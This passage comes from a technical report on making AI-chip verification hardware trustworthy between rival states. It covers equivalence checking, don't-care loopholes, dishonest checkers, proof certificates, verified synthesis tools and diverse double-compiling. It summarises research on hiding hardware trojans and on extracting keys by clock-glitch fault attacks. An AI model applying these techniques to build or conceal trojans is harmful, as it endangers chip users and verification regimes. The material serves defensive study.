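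How much closed circuit blocks matter depends on where the verification happens. A small chip that sits beside an AI chip, records snapshots and signs reports could work with just a simple processor core, some memory, a cipher and a slow connection. Open designs exist for most of these, and engineers could write the rest. Refusing closed blocks in a leading AI chip would mean replacing its fastest and most valuable parts or opening them to inspection, and its maker would fear that a rival state's inspectors might pass the designs to a competitor. This is a strong reason to keep the verification functions in a separate, simple chip.

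Where a closed core is unavoidable, designers of the rest of the chip have to allow for the possibility that it is malicious. Basak, Bhunia and colleagues (2017), in *Security Assurance for System-on-Chip Designs With Untrusted IPs*, argue that existing tests and trust checks for individual cores cannot assure the security of a whole chip that contains untrusted ones. A single bad core might leak secrets from elsewhere on the chip or make it fail at a critical moment. Designers can limit the damage by restricting what the core can reach, or by using equivalent cores from several sellers and comparing their results. A closed core that handles only data already encrypted and signed elsewhere could delay or block a report, but it could not forge one without the key. If it held the signing key, it could forge any number of reports, so the signing circuit is where either state should be least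 willing to accept a block it cannot read.

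## Checking that the gates match the source

Two states that can read a chip's RTL still have to check whether the netlist does the same thing. Equivalence checking can prove this for every input, whereas simulation cannot rule out a difference because a trojan's trigger can be too rare for any test to hit.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojans and the Problem of Trust in Integrated Circuits* points out that most verification aims to show that a circuit does what it should, which gives little confidence that it does nothing else. A 2015 design conference challenged engineers to introduce bugs that a high-quality set of formal tests would miss, which was fairly easy to do with a malicious change. An equivalence check compares the gates with the whole source rather than with a list of expected behaviours, so anything extra in the gates that affects an output counts as a difference.

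### The miter

The standard method, according to *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), is to join the two circuits into a larger one called a miter, like the test circuit in Wiersema's method. The two circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each output yᵢ of the source with the same output of the netlist and gives 1 if they differ. An OR gate then combines all the comparisons:

- z = OR over all i of (yᵢ from the source xor yᵢ from the gates)

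A solver searches for an input that makes z equal to 1. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

The small adder in the two-bit counter from the first section can serve as an example. Its inputs are the low bit, a, and the enable signal, b. Its outputs are the new low bit, a XOR b, and a carry, a AND b, which flips the high bit when it is 1. Suppose the netlist has an OR gate where the XOR gate should be.

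| a | b | New low bit, source | New low bit, gates | Carry, source | Carry, gates | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits differ only when both inputs are 1, but that makes the counter run 0, 1, 3, 1, 3 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3. If the tool had built the XOR correctly out of four NAND gates, the netlist would look very different from the source, but z would be 0 in every row.

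Nobody can write out such a table for a large circuit, so the checker translates each gate into clauses like those in Shen and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs. The AND gate that produces the carry c becomes three clauses:

- not c, or a
- not c, or b
- c, or not a, or not b

The values that satisfy all three clauses are exactly those a working AND gate can have. The checker collects the clauses for every gate in the miter and adds one that requires z to be 1. If the solver can satisfy them all, it reports SAT and has found an input on which the circuits differ. If it derives a contradiction, it reports UNSAT, which is the result the designer wants because it means no such input exists.

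A rare trigger does not help the attacker here, because the solver looks directly for input values that make the outputs differ and does not rely on the trigger coming up by chance. In the counter with the eight-wire trigger, it would find that t1 to t8 must all be 1.

### Large circuits and unfinished checks

No known method is fast on every possible circuit. Equivalence checking is still practical because synthesis usually leaves many signals in the netlist that compute the same function as signals in the source. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes sweeping, the most common approach. The checker feeds random inputs to both circuits and records which internal signals always match. It then tries to prove each of these pairs equal, starting near the inputs, and merges the pairs it has proved. By the time it reaches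 the outputs, there may be little left to prove. Basu and colleagues report that Formality, the equivalence checker from Synopsys, can check million-gate designs in under an hour.

Some circuits remain difficult to check, especially those with many multiplications. In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recover readable RTL from netlists and had to prove each result equivalent to the original. They classify each result as equivalent, not equivalent or unknown. They also point out that an earlier tool, WolFEx, reports success if it runs out of time without finding a difference. For a verification chip, an unfinished check should count as a failed one. Otherwise an attacker could hide a trojan in a large multiplier and rely on the check running out of time.

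### Circuits with a clock

The outputs of a clocked circuit depend on the bits in its flip-flops as well as its current inputs. If every flip-flop in the source has a counterpart in the netlist, the checker can treat the stored bits in both circuits as extra inputs and their next values as extra outputs. For the two-bit counter, this gives four inputs (q1, q0, r and e) and 16 cases. Two circuits that start with the same stored bits and compute the same next bits in every case will agree on every later clock cycle.

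This method also catches trojans with a delayed trigger, such as the one set off by a 40-bit counter. The counter's flip-flops match nothing in the source, so the checker can give them any value, including the one that activates the trojan.

Retiming, in which a synthesis tool moves flip-flops across gates to make a circuit faster or smaller, upsets the pairing. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, give a simple example. The original circuit stores two bits, a and b, and feeds them to an AND gate. The retimed circuit has the AND gate first and stores only its result, c. The checker has to discover the relation "c = a and b" and then prove that

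- the relation holds when the circuits start
- if it holds in one clock cycle, it holds in the next
- whenever it holds, the outputs agree.

Checking a relation like this is about as hard as comparing two circuits without memory, but finding the relation can be much harder. If the tool only retimed the circuit, a program can quickly reconstruct the moves. If the tool also changed what the flip-flops store, or alternated retiming with other optimisations an unknown number of times, the checker may have to work out which states the circuits can reach, and n flip-flops have 2ⁿ possible states. In complexity terms, the problem goes from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

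Seufert and Scholl's program uses simulation to find candidate relations and then tries to prove them. On a selection of retimed open designs, it far outperformed the winner of the latest hardware model-checking competition. The program also produces a certificate that another program can check, which the next section discusses. The designers of a verification chip could avoid much of the difficulty by turning retiming off. The chip would lose some speed, but that is probably acceptable if it mostly records and signs data.

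### Comparing a program with a circuit

High-level synthesis is harder to check because the original program has no clock, so the checker can compare only completed results. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial tools that make this comparison for arithmetic, including Synopsys VC Formal Datapath and Cadence C2RTL, and presents an open-source one.

EquivFusion proved that a C++ program using bubble sort and a circuit using a very different parallel method sort numbers identically. In another test, Zhu and colleagues compared a small calculation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with gates produced by Yosys. The two matched when the output was 8 bits wide but differed at 32 bits because the circuit handled the signs of intermediate values differently. The 8-bit proof was correct, but it did not cover the bits that the narrower output left out.

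For calculations that take several cycles, EquivFusion copies the circuit once for each cycle, up to a chosen number k, and compares the results after k cycles. It would miss a trojan that activates later. Zhu and colleagues also exclude circuits dominated by complicated control logic, and Basu and colleagues' AES-192 trojan was in control logic. These proofs are more practical than they were when *CAD-Base* appeared in 2019, but the designers of a verification chip would still have to worry about the high-level synthesis tool.

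### Behaviour the source leaves open

In RTL, engineers can write "x" in place of 0 or 1 to mean that either value will do. This "don't-care" lets the synthesis tool pick whichever value saves gates, but it also weakens the check, because the netlist then has to match only one of the many circuits that the source allows (Fern, 2016, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*).

Suppose a verification chip has a controller with three states: idle (00), checking a report (01) and signing it (11). The state takes two bits, s1 and s0, which leaves the code 10 unused. The source defines the "sign" output for the three states and gives x ("don't care") for 10. A strict circuit would sign only when both bits are 1. An honest tool might save a gate by signing whenever s1 is 1, since this gives the right output in all three defined states. But the circuit would then also sign in 10, even though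 the report has not been checked. A malicious tool could make 10 send the secret key to an output. The checker would accept all of these versions because the source allows any output in that state.

The controller should never enter state 10 in normal operation, but someone with physical access to the chip might force it to. *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks* (Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) explains how. If the clock runs slightly too fast, the flip-flops with the slowest incoming signals miss their new values while the others still work. In a controller for the hash function SHA-256, a clock period between 2.05 and 2.25 nanoseconds would make exactly one flip-flop fail. Lowering the voltage or heating the chip can have the same effect. If the controller skips the states that process the message, the chip outputs a fixed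 starting value as the hash. This is a realistic danger for a verification chip, because the inspected country would probably have the chip in its own data centre.

A trojan needs no such interference if the source leaves open a case that occurs in ordinary use. Fern's example is a circuit that passes on a 4-bit input, inverts it or combines it with a secret key, depending on a 2-bit control signal. The source leaves the output unspecified (x) for the fourth setting of the control signal, and the trojan outputs the key in that case. Fern tested the trojan in altered RTL and, separately, in the netlist. Cadence Conformal correctly accepted both versions because neither contradicted the source.

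Basu and colleagues doubt that such attacks would survive a commercial design flow. They consider a three-state controller whose diagram does not specify the next state from B when the input is 0. A malicious tool could add a shortcut from B to A, or turn the unused code into a hidden fourth state. Either change increased the area of this tiny circuit by 14%. The researchers argue that a later equivalence check would notice the shortcut, because the original allows three next states and the altered circuit has only one.

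This argument fails if the source marks the case as a don't-care, because the tool is supposed to choose one of the allowed outcomes. It works if only the diagram leaves the case undefined. In clocked Verilog code, a register that isn't assigned a new value keeps its old one, so the code usually defines a case that the diagram omits. The checker would then report the shortcut.

Basu and colleagues also respond to Fern's result, saying that x assignments are not standard in commercial source code, that the trojan escapes only if a checker setting called "SET X Conversion" treats x as a don't-care, and that coding-style checkers can find the x's. But engineers have used don't-cares for decades to save gates, and Fern found 538 don't-care bits in one publicly available cryptographic processor. Equivalence checking can miss a trojan when the source leaves cases undefined, but Fern agrees that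 it catches trojans in the netlist once designers have dealt with the dangerous x's. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often real designs contain dangerous x's.

### Don't-cares inside a complete design

Hu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Why You Should Care About Don’t Cares* that a trojan can hide even when the source defines everything. Some combinations of signals cannot occur inside a circuit. For example, "a and b" and "not a" can never both be 1. No input can trigger a trojan that outputs the key only when both are 1, so the miter's z can never be 1 and the checker correctly reports that the circuits are equivalent.

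The attacker again uses a fast clock. If one of the two signals arrives too late, its flip-flop keeps an old value, and both signals can appear to be 1. Hu and colleagues tested this on an AES circuit in an FPGA. The circuit encrypted correctly at its intended speed of 100 MHz. At 232 MHz, the most common value of each output byte was the matching byte of the key, so they could read all 128 bits of the key.

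An optimiser may remove such a trojan as redundant logic. In tests on 11 circuits, the strongest don't-care optimisation in the open-source tool ABC removed every trojan that relied on an impossible combination, while weaker settings often left many in place. This helps only if the optimiser itself has not been compromised. Attackers can also avoid removal by placing flip-flops between the trigger signals and the trojan, as in the AES experiment, because most optimisers do not analyse logic across flip-flops.

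Hu and colleagues report that a design with these extra flip-flops still passed a formal equivalence check. A simpler check that pairs flip-flops should discover the leak, because it would find two that have no counterpart in the clean source and let both be 1. But if the trojan came from a dishonest seller of cores, the source would contain the extra flip-flops too. Hu and colleagues suggest testing chips at a range of clock speeds, which may activate the trojan, and tracing where secret data can flow, even through states that should never occur.

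### Removing the tool's freedom

In *Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools*, Potkonjak (2010) proposed specifying a design so completely that a CAD tool has no room to add malicious circuitry. Untrusted tools would still do the difficult optimisation, and the designers would write very simple tools to check the results and adjust the specification.

In the three-state controller, the designers would replace the x with a rule that the code 10 never signs and always returns to idle. The checker would then reject both the malicious circuit and the one that saves a gate. One wrong bit would no longer be enough to get a signature from the idle state, but it would still be enough from the checking state, because 01 and 11 differ by a single bit. The choice of codes therefore matters too, and Nahiyan and colleagues propose ways of choosing them to resist faults.

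The overhead of removing this freedom varies greatly with the method. *Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines* (Dunbar and Qu, 2014) proposes a scheme whose overhead Basu and colleagues put at about 90%, which they call unrealistic for any practical design. But besides filling in missing cases, the scheme also uses modified flip-flops to keep ordinary states from reaching protected ones, according to Nahiyan and colleagues. They add that it makes timing, testing and equivalence checking harder, and does not stop unauthorised moves between two protected states. Dunbar and Qu tested it on a standard set of sequential circuits, so the 90% figure probably applies to controllers and not whole chips.

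Fern's figures are much lower. Replacing every don't-care in the main module of the cryptographic processor with a fixed value increased the module's area by 8%, while replacing only the 35 bits that were definitely dangerous increased it by 0.04%. To find these bits, Fern used a miter with two copies of the same circuit, one with the don't-care bit set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. If the miter's output, z, can be 1, the bit affects an output of the circuit, and a trojan could use it to leak a signal.

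For a small verification chip, 8% is an acceptable overhead for banning x altogether. The ban would be easy to enforce, because a program can search the source for violations. It would still leave some of the chip's behavior unspecified. Fern notes that nobody can specify the correct value of every signal in a large chip in every cycle. For example, a specification may not define the output of a data queue when nothing is reading from it. The RTL will still produce some value there, and equivalence checking will confirm that the gates produce the same one. But a dishonest engineer could write a leak into that part of the RTL, and equivalence checking would miss it because the gates would match the source.

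### A dishonest checker

A corrupted equivalence checker could print "equivalent" without finishing the proof, skip one output, or treat every x as a don't-care even when the user has told it not to. Basu and colleagues say this last method could hide changes made by a malicious synthesis tool. They rate attacks through verification tools as practical, stealthy and high in impact, because later tools would not detect them.

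The experiment used SymbiYosys, an open-source bounded model checker, to look for violations of stated properties in circuits with known trojans, including two versions of AES that leak secret information. In the example AES trojan, the circuit reveals eight bits of the key after receiving four particular inputs in order. SymbiYosys found both AES trojans when it searched four cycles ahead but neither when it searched three, so a corrupted checker would only have to stop one cycle early to miss them. The shorter searches took 19 and 15 seconds instead of 27 and 21, which users might notice if they knew what to expect. An uncorrupted checker can also stop too soon. A five-cycle search missed two trojans in a different processor that would have taken more than 100 cycles to find.

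As a defence, Basu and colleagues suggest planting a known fault that violates the property only in the last cycle of the requested search. If the checker reports no problem, the designers know that it stopped early. The same idea works for equivalence checkers. To test EquivFusion, Zhu and colleagues reversed the sorting order in their C++ program, and the tool reported a difference. Fern uses a similar technique, mutation testing, which makes many small changes to a design and records which ones the tests miss.

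Planted faults are good at exposing a checker that misses many differences, whether through bugs or tampering, but less good at exposing one that misses only a few. If a checker compares 10,000 pairs of signals and always ignores one of them, a hundred faults in random places would have only a 1% chance of exposing it. The designers could instead plant a fault at every pair in a test copy and see whether the checker lists them all. Even this would not expose a checker programmed to ignore only the differences caused by one particular trojan.

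Jin (2014), in *EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs*, judged the synthesis tool Synopsys Design Compiler by its output instead of its code. Jin proved that an AES netlist produced by the tool had certain security properties, and concluded that the tool was trustworthy in producing that netlist. The proof is useful evidence about the netlist, but the tool could treat another design differently.

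### Files that change after the check

An equivalence check applies only to the files that the checker read. After synthesis, other tools add test circuitry and clock buffers and make late timing repairs, each producing a new netlist. Designers can check these steps one at a time, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But the file that passes one check must be exactly the file that enters the next step. The place-and-route attack that Basu and colleagues describe violates this condition by sending one netlist to the checker and another to the factory. It could reintroduce the hidden states and shortcuts that the check after synthesis would have caught.

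To guard against this, the designers could record a hash of every file they check, keep the hashes on a separate computer and compare them at each handover. The last comparison should start from the layout file the factory will receive. No comparison of design files can detect a change the factory makes afterwards.

Test circuitry creates another gap. It links the flip-flops into long chains so that the factory can load and read their contents. This deliberately changes the chip's behaviour, so designers usually tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. The check would then miss a trojan that is active only in test mode. Writing the test circuitry into the source and running a second comparison with test mode on would close the gap.

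### One vendor's tool, another vendor's checker

If the same company supplies the synthesis tool and the checker, it can insert a trojan and hide it. Buying them from different companies, as Basu and colleagues recommend, forces an attacker to corrupt both and make the checker ignore the exact trojan that the synthesis tool inserts. Using separate suppliers also helps catch unintentional errors. If the two tools share the code for reading Verilog, they may misread the source in the same way, and the translation bugs that Solt and Razavi exploited could pass the check.

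Zhu and colleagues list several tools that compare RTL with gates, including Formality, Conformal, ABC and an extension of Yosys called EQY. These tools are not necessarily independent of one another. Yosys contains a copy of ABC, so using ABC to check a netlist from Yosys partly means using ABC to check its own work. Two checkers on one computer may load the same corrupted library, and a government that can pressure one domestic vendor can probably pressure two.

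Rival states don't have to agree on a checker, because each can run its own on the same files. An American team might prefer a commercial product to EquivFusion, for example, because some of EquivFusion's developers work at a Chinese national centre for design tools in Nanjing. One capable, uncompromised checker is enough to expose a mismatch if the states investigate every difference it reports.

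When two equivalence checkers disagree, engineers can usually find out which is right. A checker that reports a difference also supplies an input that causes it, such as a = 1 and b = 1 in the small adder. Engineers from both states can run that input through their own simulators, or trace it through the gates by hand, to see whether the outputs differ. For a clocked circuit, they also have to check whether the chip could ever reach the stored values in the example, either in normal operation or through a fault. A checker that reports the circuits are equivalent gives engineers no such example to test, so they still have to take the result on trust even if a second checker agrees.

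## Tools and checkers that supply a proof

A solver that finds no difference between two circuits can output a proof for a second program to check, as with Wiersema's proofs about bitstreams and the proofs that some sellers attach to cores. The solver can be huge, secret and made by a company the user distrusts, because if a bug or back door makes it wrongly report that the circuits match, it can't supply a valid proof. The checker can be short because it doesn't have to search for anything.

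### A proof small enough to read

Take four clauses about two signals, a and b:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of values, so no combination satisfies all of them. Solvers can prove this by resolution, the method of combining clauses that Shen and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs also use. Clauses 1 and 2 give "a", and clauses 3 and 4 give "not a". Those two results contradict each other, so combining them leaves an empty clause.

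An equivalence check works the same way with more clauses. Suppose the source defines a carry c as "a and b", while the netlist uses a NAND gate with output n, followed by an inverter with output d. The claim that the two circuits differ becomes ten clauses:

- For c: (not c or a), (not c or b), (c or not a or not b)
- For n: (n or a), (n or b), (not n or not a or not b)
- For d: (d or n), (not d or not n)
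- For the difference between c and d: (c or d), (not c or not d)

The first four steps of the proof show that c cannot be 1, and the next five show that it cannot be 0.

| Step | Clauses combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not n or not a or not b) with (not c or a) | not n or not b or not c |
| 2 | Step 1 with (not c or b) | not n or not c |
| 3 | Step 2 with (d or n) | d or not c |
| 4 | Step 3 with (not c or not d) | not c |
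| 5 | (c or d) with (not d or not n) | c or not n |
| 6 | Step 5 with (n or a) | c or a |
| 7 | Step 5 with (n or b) | c or b |
| 8 | Step 6 with (c or not a or not b) | c or not b |
| 9 | Step 7 with step 8 | c |
| 10 | Step 4 with step 9 | nothing left |

A checker for such proofs looks up the two clauses named in each step and confirms that they combine as stated. It doesn't check whether the clauses describe the circuit correctly, so it would also approve a valid proof about the wrong clauses. The program that turns the source and the netlist into clauses therefore has to be trustworthy too.

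### Certificates for circuits with memory

When a synthesis tool has moved flip-flops, the relation between the two circuits' stored bits, such as "c = a and b", can serve as the certificate. Seufert and Scholl pass it to a separate program, Certifaiger, which checks the three conditions from the previous section. Certifaiger took less than 10 seconds on all but three of the certificates. The slowest check took 449.5 seconds, for a relation that had taken 53 minutes to find.

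Equivalence checkers often move flip-flops to line up the two circuits before comparing them. A certificate for the rearranged circuits would not apply to the originals, so Seufert and Scholl's program records its moves and translates the relation back. If it replaced flip-flops a and b at the inputs of an AND gate with one flip-flop c at the output, it replaces c in the relation with "a and b". Seufert and Scholl prove that this translation is sound, but the user doesn't have to rely on that proof, because Certifaiger checks the final relation against the original circuits.

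The program certified every test design that the synthesis tool had only retimed. When the tool had also restructured the logic between flip-flops, the program ran out of time or memory on several designs, including two that dprove, the equivalence checker in ABC, solved in about 20 seconds. Dprove repeatedly simplifies the circuits and produces no certificate. Seufert and Scholl leave certifying more of these simplifications to future work. Their program reads circuits in AIGER, a format with little more than AND gates, inverters and flip-flops, so the certificate does not cover the translation from Verilog into AIGER.

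A valid certificate of this kind covers only the states the circuits can reach from their starting values. Pairing the flip-flops gives a stronger guarantee, because it can also expose trojans that rely on a fast clock. This is another reason to turn retiming off for a verification chip in a rival's data centre.

### Proving the tool correct once and for all

The alternative is to prove that a tool translates every design correctly, so individual chips don't need certificates. In *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis*, Braibant and Chlipala (2013) used Coq to prove this for a compiler for Fe-Si, a small hardware language they designed. But few engineers write Fe-Si, and the designers of a verification chip would probably want to use Verilog.

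Lööw (2021) presents *Lutsig*, a verified compiler from a subset of Verilog to a netlist of FPGA lookup tables. Lööw proved in HOL4, another program for writing and checking proofs, that the netlist behaves as the source prescribes. The last step uses certificates instead. An unverified program chooses the lookup tables, an outside SAT solver shows that each table matches the gates it replaces, and HOL4 itself rebuilds the solver's proof. Lööw expected a good optimiser to be too slow to run inside the prover, and this arrangement lets users swap in any optimiser.

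Lutsig's output can be much less efficient than a commercial tool's. It needed 32 lookup tables for a simple averaging filter, compared with 29 for Xilinx's Vivado, and 1,087 for a short loop translated from C, compared with 59. The 2021 version had no optimisation passes and could not handle division, bit shifts, less-than comparisons or designs made of several modules. Vivado handled placement, routing and bitstream generation, and no proof covered those steps.

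Lööw also had to decide what Verilog means. The language standard describes how a simulator should run a program, but IEEE has withdrawn the standard for synthesis, and each vendor's manual now fills the gap. The two meanings can conflict, as Lööw (2022), in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*, illustrates with a block that should contain no memory:

- y = tmp or c
- tmp = a and b

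A simulator computes y from the old value of tmp, which requires memory, but a synthesis tool may build plain gates for "(a and b) or c". Commercial tools sometimes warn about such conflicts, sometimes stop, and sometimes silently produce a circuit that differs from the simulation. The 2022 version of Lutsig, which added support for these memory-free blocks, refuses to compile a block if the two meanings disagree, and Lööw proved that it always refuses in such cases. Two states could adopt the same rule for a shared chip, so that they find these conflicts before they lead to a dispute over what a line of source meant.

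High-level synthesis also has a verified tool, Vericert, which extends a verified C compiler to produce Verilog. Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*. It handles most of C, including all integer operations, function calls and local arrays, but the published list of supported features does not include floating-point arithmetic. Its circuits were about the same size as those of an unverified tool but about ten times slower, or twice as slow if the program did no division. Herklotz and Wickerson (2024), in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, made them 2.1 times faster by packing operations into clock cycles more efficiently, which brought Vericert's performance close to that of one open-source tool running similar optimisations. Pardalos, Herklotz and Wickerson, in *Resource Sharing for Verified High-Level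 Synthesis*, acknowledge that Vericert could not compete with established tools on performance and work on letting operations share hardware.

Vericert's guarantee, like a proof that the RTL matches the C program, would rule out Basu and colleagues' AES-192 trojan but probably not the attacks on speed and power.

Other researchers are verifying a compiler piece by piece. FIRRTL is an intermediate language that sits between Chisel, a modern hardware language, and Verilog. Its programs often omit the number of bits in a signal, and the compiler has to work it out. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL*, give an example in which a register x drops its top bit, adds a 4-bit input and stores the result. An addition needs one bit more than its wider operand, so the width w of x must satisfy

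w ≥ max(w − 1, 4) + 1

The smallest solution is 5, but the official compiler, firtool, fails to find it because x depends on itself. Wang and colleagues proved that if any solution exists, there is a smallest one, and they verified a program that finds it. On a large set of designs, including three real processors, the program solved more cases than firtool and was usually faster. It doesn't handle the general form of one operation, a left shift by a variable amount. It also replaces only one of the compiler's many passes, and a fully verified compiler remains a long-term goal.

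Proofs about tools are subject to Thompson's problem. Wang and colleagues extract OCaml code from their proof, and an OCaml compiler must then turn that code into a runnable program. A corrupted compiler could put anything in that program, even if the proof about its source is sound. Certificates avoid this problem for the synthesis tool, because a valid certificate is equally good evidence whoever built the tool. They also keep working when the vendor releases a new version. For a verification chip, certificates look like the better choice, with verified tools as a useful addition.

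### One researcher and a fleet of AI agents

Machine-checked proofs used to take experts years, so few projects used them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey, working alone with consumer subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude, produced a small RISC-V processor, a compiler for it and a large body of mathematics in five weeks. AI agents wrote all the RTL and all the proofs. Hickey read none of the proofs and relied on the proof language Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Hickey's job was to decide what to prove and to confirm that the formal statements meant what they should.

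Four links connect the specification to the netlist, and the kernel checked only the first:

- Link 1 runs from the specification to the circuit descriptions that Lean produced. The Lean kernel checked it.
- Link 2 runs from those descriptions to the Verilog that the design tools read. Yosys checked it with a SAT solver.
- Link 3 is a miter for the synthesis step. Hickey does not explain how it differs from link 4.
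- Link 4 runs from the Verilog to the synthesised netlist. Yosys checked it, again with a SAT solver.

Hickey mentions no certificates from the Yosys checks. The design went through LibreLane, a successor to the OpenLane flow. LibreLane also uses Yosys for synthesis, so Yosys was probably checking its own output. The kernel could not check links 2 and 4 instead because, according to Hickey's survey of 11 August 2026, nobody had published a general program for importing Verilog into Lean. The project's own importer handled only the simple netlists from its own flow.

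Link 1 covered less than a third of the design's stored state. Of the 902 flip-flops in the version submitted for manufacture on 10 August, 288 (31.9%) came from kernel-checked Lean descriptions. The other 614 came from RTL that the agents had written directly, which an equivalence check takes as given. Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but gives no updated ratio. In the revised design's layout, about a quarter of the 11,212 logic cells were timing repairs and clock buffers that the layout tools had added.

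Hickey's broader claim is that AI turns verification from a cost into a saving, but the evidence for this is thin. The project measured how much verification added to its costs, then withdrew the figure the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. It couldn't calculate a price per theorem because it used flat-rate subscriptions. Hickey had also spent years building proof systems, and was at work for about 37 of the 117 hours in the one period with detailed records. The chip is due in May 2027. The project does show that a single expert can now produce machine-checked hardware in weeks.

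### Importing Verilog into Lean

*Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published a month before Hickey's paper, describes a translator for part of SystemVerilog, the current version of Verilog. The translator turns a design into a Lean function that takes the stored bits and the inputs and returns the stored bits for the next cycle. Lyu and colleagues tried it on six small designs, including a keyboard controller and a data queue. Lean accepted all 403 resulting theorems in under six seconds. Of the theorems, 358 were supporting lemmas and 45 were properties an engineer might care about, such as that a counter keeps its value when it isn't enabled. Fixed templates generated the proofs in this test, without a language model. Like the properties a core's buyer might list, these 45 leave much of a design's behavior unspecified, so a design could satisfy them and still contain a trojan.

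In November, *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) went much further, using AI agents to prove that RTL matches an independent reference model for every input. The two often differ too much for a direct proof. A hardware divider, for instance, works out a few digits of the answer per cycle, while the reference model divides in one operation. The agents therefore write intermediate models. For the divider, one describes the digit-by-digit method using ordinary integers, and another specifies what the floating-point standard requires. Random tests eliminate bad models within seconds, and the agents then prove that each remaining model matches its neighbours.

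The table compares their system, TheoremV, with a commercial checker that had up to 24 hours for each design.

| Design | Reference model | Commercial checker | TheoremV | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point adder | SoftFloat, a C library | 25 seconds | 8 h 3 min | 1,826 |
| Floating-point multiplier | SoftFloat | Out of time | 7 h 58 min | 21,782 |
| Floating-point divider | SoftFloat | Out of time | 10 h 46 min | 35,026 |
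| Fused multiply-add unit | SoftFloat | Out of time | 29 h 39 min | 170,923 |
| Matrix unit from Nvidia's NVDLA | Nvidia's C++ model | Out of time | 6 h 48 min | 121,175 |
| PicoRV32 processor | Official RISC-V specification | Cannot express the task | 12 h 59 min | 77,580 |

The adder result shows that the older method is still better where it works. The other results cover circuits that have always been hard for equivalence checkers, and PicoRV32 is about the size of the processor that a separate verification chip might use.

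The agents also found a bug in PicoRV32 that comparing gates with RTL would not have revealed. The RISC-V specification requires a processor to ignore certain reserved bits in the FENCE instruction, but PicoRV32 treats them as a register name and sets that register to zero. The unmodified core therefore violates the specification, so the finished proof presumably covers a corrected core or leaves this case out.

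TheoremV's importer comes close to the general one that Hickey lacked. It handled all six designs. When Cao and colleagues used the Rtl2lean translator in their system instead, it failed on all six, because of unsupported syntax or because Lean took too long. TheoremV's importer is still limited to designs with a single clock and no x values, but that would be enough for a simple verification chip.

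Importing a circuit into Lean still leaves a gap in trust. Cao and colleagues tested their translator thoroughly against simulators but did not prove it correct, and it relies on Yosys to read the Verilog. A translation error like those Solt and Razavi found in Yosys could therefore affect both the import and the synthesis, and the Lean proof would then be about the same wrong circuit that the factory builds. Cao and colleagues compared RTL with reference models but did not try comparing it with a netlist, which links 2 and 4 would need. Importing both the RTL and the netlist into Lean looks feasible, and using a different Verilog reader for each would make a shared error less likely.

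### What remains to be trusted

Even with a valid proof for every link, the conclusion depends on several things that no proof in the chain can establish.

| Item in the trusted base | A fault that a valid proof would miss |
|---|---|
| The specification | It omits a requirement, or permits a leak |
| The meaning given to Verilog, and the program that applies it | The prover and the synthesis tool read the same line differently |
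| The cell models | The model describes a NAND gate, but the cell in the layout does something more |
| The proof checker | A bug lets a false theorem through |
| The computer that runs the checker | A corrupted machine displays "accepted" whatever the checker found |

The specification is probably the weakest item for a large design. The RISC-V reference model has 56,482 lines in Lean, compared with 1,240 for PicoRV32 itself. Many companies and researchers use that specification and would notice errors in it, but a specification written for one verification chip would have far fewer readers. Hickey's method helps those readers somewhat by having the agents write a simpler statement of each theorem and prove that it follows from the original. The simpler statement may leave out part of what the agents proved, but it can't overstate it.

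A state can reduce how much of the proof checker it has to trust. Hickey allowed only Lean's three standard axioms and banned native_decide, which accepts the result of running compiled code as proof and so adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Cao and colleagues' agents used bv_decide, a SAT-based command that normally relies on a similar shortcut. Anyone who receives a proof should have Lean list the axioms it depends on.

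Lutsig's proof and Hickey's four links stop at the netlist, so somebody still has to compare the layout with the netlist named in the theorem and inspect the cells.

As with equivalence checkers, rival states can each use their own proof checker on their own computer. A basic resolution checker is short enough for one person to write and another to read in full, but it still has to be compiled before it can run.

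## Rebuilding the tools through a second toolchain

Two rival states could read every line of a proof checker's source and still run a corrupted copy, because the compiler that built it might carry Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests a compiler for this attack by rebuilding it through a second, unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details, proved under what conditions the test is valid, and tried it on real compilers.

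In Wheeler's notation, c(s, X) is the program that results when compiler X translates source code s. The test involves

- cA, the suspect executable, and sA, the source code it supposedly came from
- cP, its parent, meaning the compiler that supposedly produced cA, and sP, the parent's source code
- cT, a second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler.

The auditor then takes three steps:

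1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
2. Compile the suspect's source with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

Many suppliers build each release of a compiler with itself, in which case sP and sA are the same.

### A clean compiler and a corrupted one

Thompson's compiler is a convenient example because its clean and corrupted executables differ in size. Suppose that the compiler compiles itself and that an auditor has the clean source, one of the two executables and an unrelated compiler.

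| Step | Suspect is honest | Suspect is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect recompiles its own source | 10,724 bytes, identical to the suspect | 12,918 bytes, identical to the suspect |
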